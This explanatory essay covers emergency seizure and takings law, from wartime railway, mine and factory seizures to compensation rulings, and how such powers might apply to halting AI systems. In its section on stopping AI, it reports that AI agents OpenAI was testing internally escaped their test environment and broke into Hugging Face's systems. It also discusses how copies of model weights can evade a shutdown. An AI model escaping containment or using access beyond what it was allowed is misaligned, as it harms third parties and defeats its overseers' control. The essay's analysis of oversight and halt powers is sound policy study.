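# Emergency requisition and seizure of private facilities with just compensation

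## Requisition, seizure and buyout: the basic terms

In an emergency requisition, a state uses emergency powers to take private property, or the use of it, whether or not the owner agrees, and pays the owner afterwards. Governments have used it on railways, factories, coal mines and steelworks. It is one of several ways to control what happens inside a private facility. Officials can also order the owner to stop operating, or offer the owner money to close. These options differ largely in who bears the cost. A government normally has to pay for a facility it takes over, but often pays nothing if it orders a stop and leaves the property with its owner.

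The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order restricted only access, and the company kept the models and control over them. A government that feared a more dangerous system might be able to rely on such an order, or it might need to seize or buy something. Which it would need depends partly on property law much older than AI and partly on what an AI system physically consists of.

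### Orders, takings and purchases

A halt order is a government order that stops an activity but leaves the property in its owner's hands. When a health inspector closes a restaurant kitchen because of rats, the restaurateur still owns the ovens and has the keys. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded two models of the Boeing 737 in March 2019, the airlines kept their aircraft but could not fly them. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also a halt order.

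Seizure means taking possession or control of a facility, whether or not the law authorises it or ownership changes. Police who tow a car to the pound have seized it, even if the driver later proves the tow was unlawful, and the driver owns the car throughout. Requisition is narrower because it implies emergency powers and later payment. For example, a county requisitions an excavator when it commandeers the machine from a builder during a flood and pays for the hire afterwards.

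Condemnation is the procedure by which the US government takes property compulsorily and a court sets the price. It does not require an emergency, and the usual example is a field in the path of a new road. It can require considerable preparation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), the Secretary of Transportation may condemn land for an interstate highway only after the state has requested it and agreed to pay part of the cost, and the Secretary has determined that the state cannot acquire the land itself in time.

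Nationalisation permanently transfers a company's shares or property to the state, as when a city takes ownership of a private bus company and keeps its buses running. A negotiated buyout is a purchase, or a paid agreement to close, that the owner is free to refuse. If a city offers a family the market price for a house on a flood plain and the family refuses, the city must raise its offer, give up or turn to compulsion.

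One event can fit several of these terms. Soldiers who occupy a factory have seized it. If a statute authorises this and promises payment, the seizure is also a requisition. If the state then keeps the factory permanently, the result is nationalisation.

### The Takings Clause

In the United States, the duty to pay comes from the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, under which private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". Nothing else in the Constitution expressly gives the federal government the power to take property, known as eminent domain. The Supreme Court found that power in this clause in 1875, reasoning that a duty to pay for taken property implies a power to take it. In *First English* (1987), the Court said that the clause secures compensation when an "otherwise proper interference" with property amounts to a taking, and does not limit interference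 as such.

Property under the Takings Clause includes land, movable goods and shares, although most of the case law concerns land. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies, *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that stock is private property and that taking half of it is as much a taking as taking half a house. An AI company's buildings and computer chips are also clearly property. Its most valuable asset may be a computer file, and the best guide for that is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court treated a company's trade secrets as property that the clause can protect.

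Public use is a much weaker condition than it sounds. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), five of the nine justices allowed a city to take private land and transfer it to another private party under a plan to revive the local economy. Courts defer heavily to legislatures on what counts as public use, and one of the five justices wrote that a taking need only be rationally related to a conceivable public purpose. A government that took a data centre to switch it off would probably meet that test, even though the public would never use the building.

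Just compensation means "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken", in the Supreme Court's words, quoted in Justia's *Just Compensation*. This is normally market value, though wartime cases show that market value can be very open to dispute. The compensation requirement is meant to prevent the government from making a few people bear a burden that should fall on the public as a whole.

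The hardest word to interpret in the clause is "taken". Courts treat a physical occupation as a taking almost automatically, however small it is. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings. The Supreme Court found a taking in 1982, even though the equipment filled only about one and a half cubic feet. When the government only restricts what owners may do with their property, courts weigh several factors, and owners often lose. The government may therefore owe nothing for a halt order, as the owners of American gold mines found after the Second World War.

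Payment usually comes after the taking, so the compensation requirement affects what the government eventually pays far more than how quickly it can act. In a condemnation, the government files a declaration of taking and may take possession at once, while the price is still in dispute. If officials take property without any court proceeding, the owner has to sue for compensation, which is called inverse condemnation. Most such claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order officials to stop.

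### Authority and payment

Arguments about seizure often confuse whether the official had legal power to act with whether the government must pay the owner. An owner who disputes the power asks a court to set the order aside, as the steel companies did in 1952 when President Truman seized their mills. To seek compensation, an owner brings a claim under the Takings Clause, which does not require asking for the property back.

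In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, barred landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who had not paid rent. In August 2021 the Supreme Court concluded that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its authority, since it relied on a decades-old statute about measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. Other landlords had meanwhile sued for compensation. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case in 2022, reasoning that an act without statutory authority cannot be a taking, so the landlords had no claim to compensation because the eviction ban was unlawful.

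The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in August 2024, in *Darby Development Company v. United States*. The Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), in which the government asked the Supreme Court for more time to consider an appeal, describes the dispute. Two of the three judges held that an act can be "authorized" for the purposes of a takings claim even if it is unlawful. An act normally qualifies if officials acted within the general scope of their duties and in good faith under a statute, but would tend not to if Congress had explicitly prohibited it. Judge Dyk dissented, citing a long line of precedent to argue that officials who exceed their statutory power cannot make the government liable for a taking. The full court declined to rehear the case in June 2025, although one judge who agreed with that outcome wrote that the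 question deserved the Supreme Court's guidance.

That guidance has not come. The California Apartment Association's *Federal government declines Supreme Court review in Darby* reports that the government decided not to seek Supreme Court review. The Federal Circuit's ruling matters well beyond housing, since that court hears every appeal from the Court of Federal Claims. But the judges decided only that the landlords had a case to argue, and did not award them any compensation. They also treated the ban as a physical taking because it forced landlords to leave non-paying tenants in their buildings. A company that had to switch off an online service would find it harder to show a similar occupation.

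### What stopping an AI system involves

A trained AI model is a very large file of learned numbers, called model weights, that computers load and run. Running a finished model is called inference. The weights result from the developer's spending on data, computing and research, and RAND, an American research organisation, warns that an attacker who obtained them could exploit the model for their own ends. The phrase "kill switch" is a poor fit for such a file. Perez argues that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and that lawmakers must settle who may order a stop and on what evidence, as well as what is technically possible. His study used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, autonomous systems mostly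 lacked the technical means, while cases of harm such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked clear legal authority. These proportions are rough because language models did the classifying, but they suggest that a government would need more than a valid order.

Ending public access is the easiest part, because customers reach a commercial model over the internet and the developer can switch the service off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the removal of both models on the day the directive arrived. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, explains that developers often rent the necessary machines from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The cloud company controls the hardware, while the developer controls only the software, so the cloud company could also disconnect the machines without the developer's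 help if someone told it which ones.

Ending training and internal use is harder, because a company may still be using a model that no customer can reach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public release produces signals that outsiders can observe, while internal use does not. In July 2026, for example, AI agents (systems that act through software tools) that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

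A full halt would have to reach this hidden activity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt that may need to cover pre-training (the long initial training run), post-training (the later adjustments) and deployment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also treats limits on training and inference as separate capacities, and notes that measures aimed at training matter less once a dangerous model exists. American proposals do not yet go so far. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. The bill does not mention stopping a training run, and it applies to companies that offer their systems to third parties, so a developer that kept its only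 powerful model in-house would seem to escape it.

Officials could stop a training run without the staff's cooperation by cutting the power. But they would first have to know which data centre to visit, and the company would probably still have checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, from which it could resume.

It may be impossible to secure every copy of a model's weights. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the leading openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training already spreads copies of a model across many machines, and serving the model to the public adds more in data centres that other companies own. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem. A company might be unable to prove to a foreign government that it had destroyed every copy, and one that wanted to keep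 a copy could extract it far more easily than an outside thief could.

For this reason, taking possession of a data centre secures much less than taking possession of a coal mine, where troops at the pithead control the coal underground. Troops in a data centre control the machines there, but a copy of the model's weights may be in another country. Someone with a stray copy would not need a comparable facility to use it. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips can run on a cluster of only a few. Know-how can also leave the building. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, observe that a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, but the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

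The search for copies depends on the company's staff more than any other part of a halt does, because they know where the files went and who had access to them. The government would need their help whether it seized the premises against their will or ordered the company to halt. Under the Lieu bill, the company itself would preserve the weights and confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would then check this through audits and inspections.

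Governments have usually seized private facilities to keep them running. The US government took possession of coal mines during the Second World War because strikes had stopped production or threatened to. Almost every seizure of a railway, factory or steelworks had a similar aim, and officials usually kept the same workforce and could judge success by the output. A government that seizes an AI company to stop a model has the opposite aim and cannot judge success this way. It has to establish that the model is not running anywhere, including on machines it does not know about.

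## US wartime seizures of railways, factories and mines

The US government repeatedly took over private businesses during the two world wars. Blackman's study of presidential seizures, published by Harvard, lists 71 across all periods. Most date from the Second World War, when the government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication.

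Seizures became much more common as the Second World War went on. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court case on the seizure of steel mills, Justice Felix Frankfurter counted eleven seizures of industrial facilities by President Woodrow Wilson and twelve by President Franklin Roosevelt before June 1943. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman 1959), the US Army's official history of its wartime dealings with labour, attributes 25 seizures between November 1943 and July 1945 to the War Department, about half of all those the government made. Robert Higgs, writing for the Independent Institute, counts 28 industrial properties that President Truman seized between April 1945 and August 1946, some after the fighting had ended.

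Wartime seizure orders were fairly uniform. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) reproduces the standard executive order, which directed a named official to take possession of certain plants, run them in any manner he thought necessary and employ whomever he needed. The official was usually the Secretary of War or of the Navy, though the Secretary of the Interior took the coal mines and the Secretary of Agriculture the meat-packing plants. Willcox and Landis conclude that, despite these broad powers, a seizure was usually "little more than a formal gesture", enough to bluff or cajole employers and workers into continuing production. *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944), a typical late-war order covering companies around Toledo, Ohio, left the managers in their jobs as far as possible and required the Army to leave within 60 days of restoring normal output.

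### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The largest seizure, that of the railways, had the firmest legal basis. In August 1916, eight months before the United States entered the First World War, Congress included a sentence in an army spending act that empowered the President, in time of war, to take possession of any transportation system and use it to move troops and war material, or for other needs connected with the emergency. Wilson used this power on December 26, 1917. His proclamation, reprinted in the United States Railroad Administration's *Public Acts, Proclamations by the President* (1919), placed the country's railways, except electric street lines, under federal control from noon on December 28.

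Before Wilson took over the railways, a committee of their executives had been trying to run the lines as a single system. He praised their zeal and ability, and his takeover was not a response to a strike or to defiant owners. But sending traffic by the most efficient route moved earnings from one company to another, and the committee had no power to compensate the companies that lost revenue. Several railways had already lost money by following its instructions. Wilson wanted to solve this problem and to stop railway borrowing from interfering with the government's own.

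President Wilson put William McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury, in charge as Director General of Railroads. The proclamation kept the companies' directors, officers and employees working under their companies' names until McAdoo ordered otherwise, and allowed regular dividends and interest payments to continue. McAdoo then chose experienced railway managers as his regional and district directors. According to Financial History (2024), they were to set aside their loyalty to individual companies. A railway worker might still have the same immediate boss and work under the same company name, but the Director General's orders now overrode all others.

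The government took control within two days, but it took almost three months to settle the terms of payment by law. In the Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918, Congress (1918) authorised the President to guarantee each railway an annual payment no higher than its average operating income over the three years to June 30, 1917:

maximum annual payment = (income in year 1 + income in year 2 + income in year 3) ÷ 3

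A railway that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million could therefore receive up to $10 million for each year of federal control. If the government earned $13 million from the line, it kept the extra $3 million, but it still owed the guaranteed sum if it earned only $6 million. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated the railways and held their accounts, certified the average. The government agreed to pay one large company, the Northern Pacific, $30,130,068.81 a year, as Judge Williams recorded in a later lawsuit.

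The President could pay a company that rejected the government's figure up to 90 per cent of the estimated amount while a board of three referees examined the claim. If the two sides still disagreed, either could go to the Court of Claims, which treated the referees' report as good evidence unless someone rebutted it. The side that owed money paid 6 per cent interest.

Under the Act, railway revenue belonged to the United States, but the same company officers continued to hold and record it as before. A $500 million fund covered deficits, new equipment and, where necessary, the owners' compensation. The government had to return each line in substantially as good repair as it had found it. Anyone who knowingly interfered with federal control risked two years in prison. *USRA and Utah Railroads*, a local railway history, dates the return to March 1, 1920, about 26 months after the takeover.

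The railway formula relied on a record of steady income, which a young company may not have. It would yield no payment for a business that had made losses for three years while its value rose sharply. Congress anticipated a milder version of this problem and allowed the President to agree to a different sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made past earnings a plainly unfair measure. An AI developer would almost certainly ask for that exception, and the two sides would then have to argue again about what the company was worth.

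### North American Aviation, 1941

On June 9, 1941, while the United States was still at peace, Roosevelt sent troops to North American Aviation's factory in Inglewood, on the edge of Los Angeles. The company was producing about a fifth of the country's military planes. Its workers had gone on strike over pay while a federal mediation board was still considering the dispute, although their representatives had agreed to wait.

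No statute clearly covered the seizure. Roosevelt (1941), in *Executive Order 8773*, relied on his powers under the Constitution and laws in general and on the national emergency he had proclaimed two weeks earlier. He also noted that the government owned unfinished aircraft, materials and machinery inside the plant. The order left the Secretary of War to decide compensation later. It promised to return the plant once the President was satisfied that private management would run it in a way that met the country's defence needs.

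The order was timed at 10:40 a.m., and troops reached the plant the same day. Papers Past's *Strike Broken*, a newspaper report from that week, describes 2,000 pickets keeping 1,000 men from their jobs and throwing tear gas back at the police before a convoy of 50 trucks brought in the soldiers. The commanding officer soon telegraphed that employees were "streaming in", according to Papers Past's *Army Takes Over Plant*. Fairchild and Grossman record that within three days employment was back to normal and production had resumed. Roosevelt ordered the plant's return on July 2, a little more than three weeks after the seizure, in *North American Aviation, Inc. Executive order* (1941).

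The Army carried out the seizure with almost no preparation. The War Department had been studying plant seizures, but more as an academic exercise than as a plan, and officials did not write up the findings until after the troops had gone in.

The intervention had considerable help, however, because it was not aimed at the company and some workers wanted to get past the pickets. National union leaders also supported it because they wanted to curb left-wing strikes, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2025). Attorney General Robert Jackson said the scene resembled an insurrection more than a strike, and he had to return to the episode as a Supreme Court justice in the 1952 steel case. In practice, the soldiers restored access to the plant, and the people who knew how to build the aircraft were already inside or willing to come back.

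### The coal mines and the War Labor Disputes Act

Coal was a harder case because almost the whole workforce opposed the government. In November 1941 the War Department had debated sending troops to run steel companies' mines, but Roosevelt persuaded the union and the owners to accept arbitration. In 1943 the United Mine Workers, led by John L. Lewis, were in dispute with the entire industry and with the National War Labor Board, the wartime tribunal for labour disputes. On May 1 Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior, Harold Ickes, to take over the struck mines, and Ickes took nominal possession the same day.

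Little changed at the mines, where the existing managers stayed on and ran them for the government. The miners did not treat government possession as a settlement, and they walked out again in June while the mines were still under federal control. By mid-October the government had returned the mines, but it seized them again when another strike began in November. Fairchild and Grossman put the year's losses in coal at more than nine million working days, most of them in four industry-wide stoppages. The owners had less reason to resist, since the government was trying to get their mines working, though one small company, Pewee Coal, later won an important judgment on what a seizure costs.

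The strikes also changed the law. Until then, Congress had given the President no express power to seize a plant because of a strike. In mid-May the War Department still opposed new criminal penalties because it believed they would upset the unions' voluntary pledge not to strike. By mid-June the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had changed his mind, citing the coal dispute in particular. On June 25, 1943, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act (the Smith-Connally Act) over Roosevelt's veto.

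The Act gave the President the express power he had lacked. It required unions to give 30 days' notice and hold a secret ballot before a strike, and it gave the National War Labor Board a statutory basis. It also made it a crime to organise or encourage a strike in a plant the government had seized, though an individual who simply stopped work committed no offence. One labour scholar, whom Willcox and Landis quote, observed that strikers had almost always gone back to work under government possession, although they were not legally required to, but that officials were often unsure until the last minute whether they would.

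The Act also limited the seizing agency, which normally had to keep existing terms of employment; only the Board could approve changes. Money was a constant difficulty because the government did not want to use public funds to pay for one side's victory. Under the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9552*, for example, the Secretary of War could pay back-dated wage increases only out of the seized plant's net operating income. Army officers were advised to withdraw at the end of a shift if the government was funding operations, and in the middle of one if the company was.

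With the new power in place, seizures became more frequent, but so did strikes, which were more numerous in 1944 than in any earlier year on record. Fairchild and Grossman judge that seizure was better at restoring production in particular plants than at stopping strikes from spreading.

### Montgomery Ward, 1944 to 1945

Montgomery Ward sold goods by mail order and through shops, and had very little to do with weapons. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, objected to the National War Labor Board and to the idea of government seizure. Early in 1944 the company refused to keep dealing with a union in Chicago, saying the union no longer represented most of the workers. The Board ordered the company to extend the union's contract until an election settled the question. The company refused again, and the workers went on strike. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*, an article about the later steel seizure,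 gives the union's membership as 12,000.

In April Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the Chicago properties. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes how Avery refused to leave his office and two soldiers carried him out while he shouted "To hell with the government!" The union won the election, and the government withdrew after about two weeks. The company then declined to renew the old contract, so the seizure settled very little.

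The dispute spread to other cities, and on December 27 Roosevelt ordered a second seizure. He declared in a statement held by the American Presidency Project that the government would not tolerate any interference with war production, a rationale that did not fit a retailer well. The War Department had argued privately that it had no business running a mail-order company and that doing so would hurt the Army's public standing. It got the job anyway because the Department of Commerce had handled the first seizure badly.

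The Army moved in on December 28 and met what Fairchild and Grossman call "a complete lack of co-operation". Officers had to take possession of the company's records and dismiss store managers and senior supervisors. They also had to seize several sites not involved in the dispute, because the other sites could not operate without them. Even routine matters, such as whether a union could use a noticeboard, required rulings from other agencies.

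Litigation slowed the Army further. On the day the Army moved in, the government asked a federal court to declare its possession lawful and stop the company from interfering, according to the opinion in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). The judge ruled that the seizure was illegal because the War Labor Disputes Act did not cover a business that distributed goods but did not produce them. He let the Army stay while the government appealed. Fearing it would harm its case, the War Department then did very little to carry out the Board's orders, which were the reason for the seizure. The appeals court reversed the decision in June 1945.

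The Army left in October, after almost ten months, with most of the union's demands in effect. The Supreme Court then disposed of the case as moot because the seizure had ended, so Avery never got a final ruling on whether the government had been entitled to take control of much of his company.

### Seizures against hostile managers

Fairchild and Grossman call seizure "an unqualified success" as a way of maintaining production. Theirs is the Army's own history, but the record broadly supports this judgement. In most of the cases it covers, however, the company co-operated and ran the plant as the Army's agent. A government that wanted to take over an AI company against its will would learn more from the few wartime cases in which management fought back, including those of Montgomery Ward and two smaller manufacturers.

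Air Associates made and sold aircraft parts. In 1941 its managers repeatedly challenged the certification of their workers' union and ignored federal mediators. Air Forces officials threatened to cancel the company's contracts, then found they could not quickly buy the parts elsewhere. On October 30 the War Department recommended seizure. Roosevelt signed the order within hours, and a colonel took possession the next morning.

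Production soon returned to normal, but there was no progress on a labour agreement until the managers had gone. Under pressure from the War Department, the board of directors reluctantly replaced them. The company was also short of money, so the government made advance payments on its military contracts. After nearly nine weeks the Army gave the plant back under its new president. Within three months the company had fallen behind on production again, and it recovered only when the old managers regained control in April 1942. Other things may have contributed to the decline, but the old managers seem to have known how to run the business, even though they had caused the trouble.

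The president and vice president of the S. A. Woods Company in Boston, which made artillery shells and woodworking machinery, together held a controlling interest, so no independent board could remove them. In August 1942 they refused to obey a War Labor Board order on union membership and arbitration, and Roosevelt had the Army take the plants, although production had not stopped. When the owners would not help run them, the War Department brought in the Murray Company of Texas, a maker of cotton-processing machinery, to do so. Murray stayed until the end of the war.

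This arrangement kept the factory running, but the Army went on buying shells from Woods even after it had other, cheaper sources. It did so because Murray did not want to make the woodworking machinery without the more profitable shell contracts, and officials feared that closing the plant would look like a defeat for the government's labour policy. The Army had taken the plants to enforce one order and held them for three years. It never again hired an outside company to run a seized business.

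Managers' hostility did not delay formal control in any of these cases. Soldiers or officials took possession within about a day of the order at Air Associates and in the second seizure of Montgomery Ward, much as they did at Inglewood. Delays came afterwards, when officials needed the business to do something its managers opposed. Officials responded by replacing the managers, which was feasible because other people knew how to machine a shell or run a department store. North American Aviation's work was more specialised, but there the company sided with the government.

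None of these cases combined hostile managers with expertise that almost nobody outside the company had, but a leading AI developer could present both problems. If its researchers sided with the managers, a government could not count on finding another company to send in, as the US government found Murray, and wartime law did not compel even ordinary workers to stay in their jobs. Shutting down the company's services would take less expertise than running them, but officials who replaced hostile managers could lose people they needed to help find copies of the model.

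## What owners were paid after a seizure

Owners of a seized business could claim just compensation whether or not they had cooperated with the Army. The Fifth Amendment contains no formula for the amount, and Congress only occasionally supplied one, as it did for the railways in 1918, so judges usually had to work it out. Most of their rules for temporary takings come from a few Supreme Court decisions between 1943 and 1951, several of which were decided by one vote.

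### Market value and the date of taking

The usual measure of just compensation is market value, which the Supreme Court described in *United States v. Miller* as "what a willing buyer would pay in cash to a willing seller". Since the owner of seized property has not agreed to sell, a court has to estimate what a voluntary sale would have brought. For a common type of truck, it can look up what similar trucks sold for that month, but factories are sold much less often, so there are fewer prices to compare. Justice Frankfurter admitted in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the result is a guess, though it should be as well informed as possible.

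Market value leaves out any special value the property has only to its owner or only to the government. A family that has run a bakery for three generations might refuse double the market price for it, but a court would ignore this attachment. A court would also ignore the government's special need for a property. If a farmer's field is worth $100,000 to other farmers and is the only place for a runway, the farmer gets $100,000.

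Courts value the property as of the date of taking, so an owner whose mill doubles in value during the lawsuit is not paid for the increase. Courts can also exclude increases from before that date. *Miller* (1943) concerned land on the probable route of a railway line that the government was moving for a federal water project. The landowners wanted the full value on the day of the taking, but the Court excluded any increase that the project had caused since Congress authorised it.

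The Supreme Court addressed just compensation again on June 23, 2026, in *Pung v. Isabella County*. A Michigan family owed $2,241.93 in property tax, and the county auctioned their house, which it had assessed at $194,400, for $76,008. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That Delinquent Taxpayers Are Not Entitled to Recover Their* (2026), the justices unanimously based compensation on the auction proceeds, provided the sale was fair. The Court confined the ruling to tax sales, so it does not extend to emergency seizures. Even *Pung Decided* (2026), a post by a lawyer for the losing family, interprets the opinion as leaving the usual rules for compulsory takings in place.

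### General Motors and the price of a short occupation

In 1928 General Motors rented a warehouse in Chicago for twenty years to store and distribute car parts. In 1942 the government wanted the 93,000 square feet that the company was still using, and on June 8 a court gave the government immediate possession until the end of June 1943. The company had to move its stock and tear out its storage bins, and the space was ready eleven days later.

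At the trial over compensation, the two sides disputed the annual rent for an empty floor. The government's expert put it at 35 cents per square foot and the company's experts at 43 cents. The jury chose about 40 cents, which came to $38,597.86. The judge did not let the jury hear about other costs that totaled about three times the award: more than $46,000 to move the stock, more than $31,000 in lost fixtures, and about $40,000 that the company still owed its landlord for the year.

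Six justices took part in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1945), and all of them considered the award too low. Justice Owen Roberts, writing for four, reasoned that a tenant with a full warehouse would not sublet it at short notice for the rent of an empty one. The court had to estimate what such a tenant would have charged. The reasonable cost of clearing the space, and perhaps of storing the goods and bringing them back, was evidence of that price, but the government did not have to pay it in full as a separate item. Fixtures were property in their own right, so the government owed their value on top of the rent.

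Roberts worried that if bare rent were enough, the government could avoid paying for the disruption by taking any building for a month or a year at a time, with options to renew. He thought the owner's loss might be a hundred times the rent. He still excluded goodwill and injury to the company's business, which courts had long refused to count when the government took property permanently.

Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black would have awarded General Motors payment for the fixtures and at least as much as the rent it owed, but they objected to counting the cost of moving. They saw no reason for courts to count that cost in a one-year occupation but ignore it when the government took a 99-year lease or the whole building.

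The next year, in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the Court refused to count moving costs for tenants whose entire remaining leases the government had taken. The government could therefore owe moving costs when it took part of a remaining lease but not when it took all of it. The Court reasoned that a tenant who will get the space back is still tied to it, while one who has lost the whole lease can settle elsewhere.

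### Kimball Laundry and the missing customers

Three brothers owned most of the Kimball Laundry Company in Omaha, Nebraska. The Army took the plant in November 1942 to wash clothes for its personnel. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the brothers stayed as operating manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The Army renewed its occupation every year and returned the laundry in March 1946.

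A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, for a total of $252,000, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The Supreme Court approved both sums. The brothers had argued that the award should instead equal the fall in the plant's market value between the day the Army arrived and the day it left. The Court rejected this measure because the occupation was temporary from the start, and because an owner whose building had held its value would receive nothing under that measure for years of lost use.

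The harder issue was the laundry's "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its ability to keep those customers. The company offered evidence that these had become worthless during the Army's three and a half years of use. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeals court agreed, reasoning that the government had not taken the customers and could not have used them.

The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision by five votes to four. Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that a government that permanently takes a shop building does not normally pay for the shop's customers, since the shopkeeper can reopen nearby and keep many of them. The laundry could not realistically do this. The Army might return the plant at the end of any year, and if the company had bought a second one, it would then have two laundries and too few customers for both. The company therefore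 had to wait, so the government had in effect taken its customers too, whether or not the government wanted them.

Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that the Army had no use for the laundry's trade routes and never used them. He also thought the result was odd, because the government would have owed nothing for the customers if it had taken the plant permanently. Frankfurter answered that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, and that an interruption leaves an owner with fewer alternatives than a permanent taking does. This argument is persuasive for a laundry, but it would be weaker for a business that could rent equivalent premises within a week.

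The Court sent the case back without awarding a sum, so that the brothers could try to prove one, and warned that the proof had to be solid. A building can be assumed to have some value, but an owner seeking compensation for customers must first show that a buyer would have paid for them. The Court suggested looking for profits above a normal return on the plant and equipment, or for past spending on winning customers. It said that even a business making a loss might have customers worth paying for.

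Under the test for unusually high profits, each side's valuation of the laundry's physical property helped its case on rent but weakened its case on whether the customers had a separate value. The laundry had earned an average of about $39,000 a year. The company valued the property at about $650,000, which supported a high rent but implied an ordinary return of 6 per cent. The government's experts preferred about $450,000, which supported a lower rent but implied a return of roughly 9 per cent, making it more likely that the customers had a separate value.

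Frankfurter also limited the government's payment to the value of temporarily controlling the trade routes. One way to estimate this value was to add up the net profit that the customers would have contributed during the occupation. This calculation excludes any profit they would have brought in afterwards, even if the occupation caused them to leave permanently.

### Pewee Coal and nominal control

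The Army emptied General Motors' warehouse and ran Kimball's laundry for itself, but when the government seized the coal mines in 1943, it left the owners' managers in charge. It later argued that it had not taken the Pewee Coal Company's mine. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). To convince the miners that the seizure was real, officials had required the managers to act as agents of the government, flown the American flag over the mine and put up signs reading "United States Property". All nine justices agreed that the government had taken the mine.

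The justices disagreed about what the government owed Pewee. The company had lost $36,128.96 between May 1 and October 12, 1943, and sued for the whole amount, but did not ask for rent. The Court of Claims, which then heard most claims for money against the federal government, awarded $2,241.26. This covered extra payments the company had made to miners because of a War Labor Board order, including a larger holiday allowance and refunds of charges for items such as lamps. Pewee accepted that figure, but the government appealed.

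Five justices upheld the award. Black and three others reasoned that whoever takes over a business becomes its proprietor, keeps the profits and bears the losses, so to them it did not matter whether Pewee would have lost even more under its own management. Justice Stanley Reed cast the fifth vote but rejected that principle, because it would make the government cover the losses of every failing railway or mine it had to take over in an emergency. He would have made the government pay only for losses its own actions had caused, such as the extra wages.

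The four dissenters would have awarded Pewee nothing, because nobody had established that it could have kept its miners at work without those concessions, or what a longer strike would have cost. They relied on a case about a small railway that came under federal control during the First World War and recovered nothing because the control had not cost it any money.

Because only four justices accepted Black's broad rule, *Pewee* is firm authority only for Reed's narrower one. The company recovered about 6 per cent of its loss. An owner who keeps running the business under nominal government control may therefore have a valid claim worth very little, while an owner whom the government shuts out can at least ask for rent.

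### Scarcity and price ceilings

Government demand often makes some goods scarce in wartime. In March 1942 a man named Cors bought a 47-year-old steam tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875. He spent $5,699.78 on repairs, did part of the work himself and took the boat to New York. Seven months after the sale, the government requisitioned the tug to heat fuel oil for warships. It offered him $9,000, but he claimed $20,000.

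In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Court of Claims had found that a requisitioned tug was worth $15,500 on the market. The government argued that $5,000 of this came from its own wartime need for vessels. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that an owner cannot charge the government for scarcity that the government's own demand created. Compensation therefore excludes any increase in value caused by the government's need for that type of vessel, its earlier requisitions of similar ones, or a reasonable expectation that it would take more.

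Frankfurter, dissenting with two other justices, made a strong argument about shortages. If the government takes half the tugs in a harbour, the rest become more valuable to companies that still have barges to move, and those companies will pay the higher price whether or not officials ever requisition another boat. He considered this an ordinary market price and thought it would be hopeless to separate the government's effect on it from everything else happening in a war economy.

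He was largely right about the second point. When the case went back, the parties found that the government had acquired 41 of the 525 tugs in New York Harbor, and only 4 of the 80 that could do the same work as Cors's. In *Cors v. United States* (1951) the Court of Claims concluded that the effect on the price was impossible to measure but negligible. It also refused to deduct the increase that came from busier wartime shipping. Cors received the full $15,500 even though he had lost the argument in the Supreme Court.

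Price controls cost owners far more. The Commodities Trading Corporation had been buying black pepper since 1933, planning to hold it until the price rose. By 1944 it had 17 million pounds, and the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of it. The legal maximum price was then 6.63 cents a pound. The company asked for 22 cents. The Court of Claims awarded 15, partly because the company could have kept the pepper until price controls ended. Pepper sold for 50 cents or more once controls ended.

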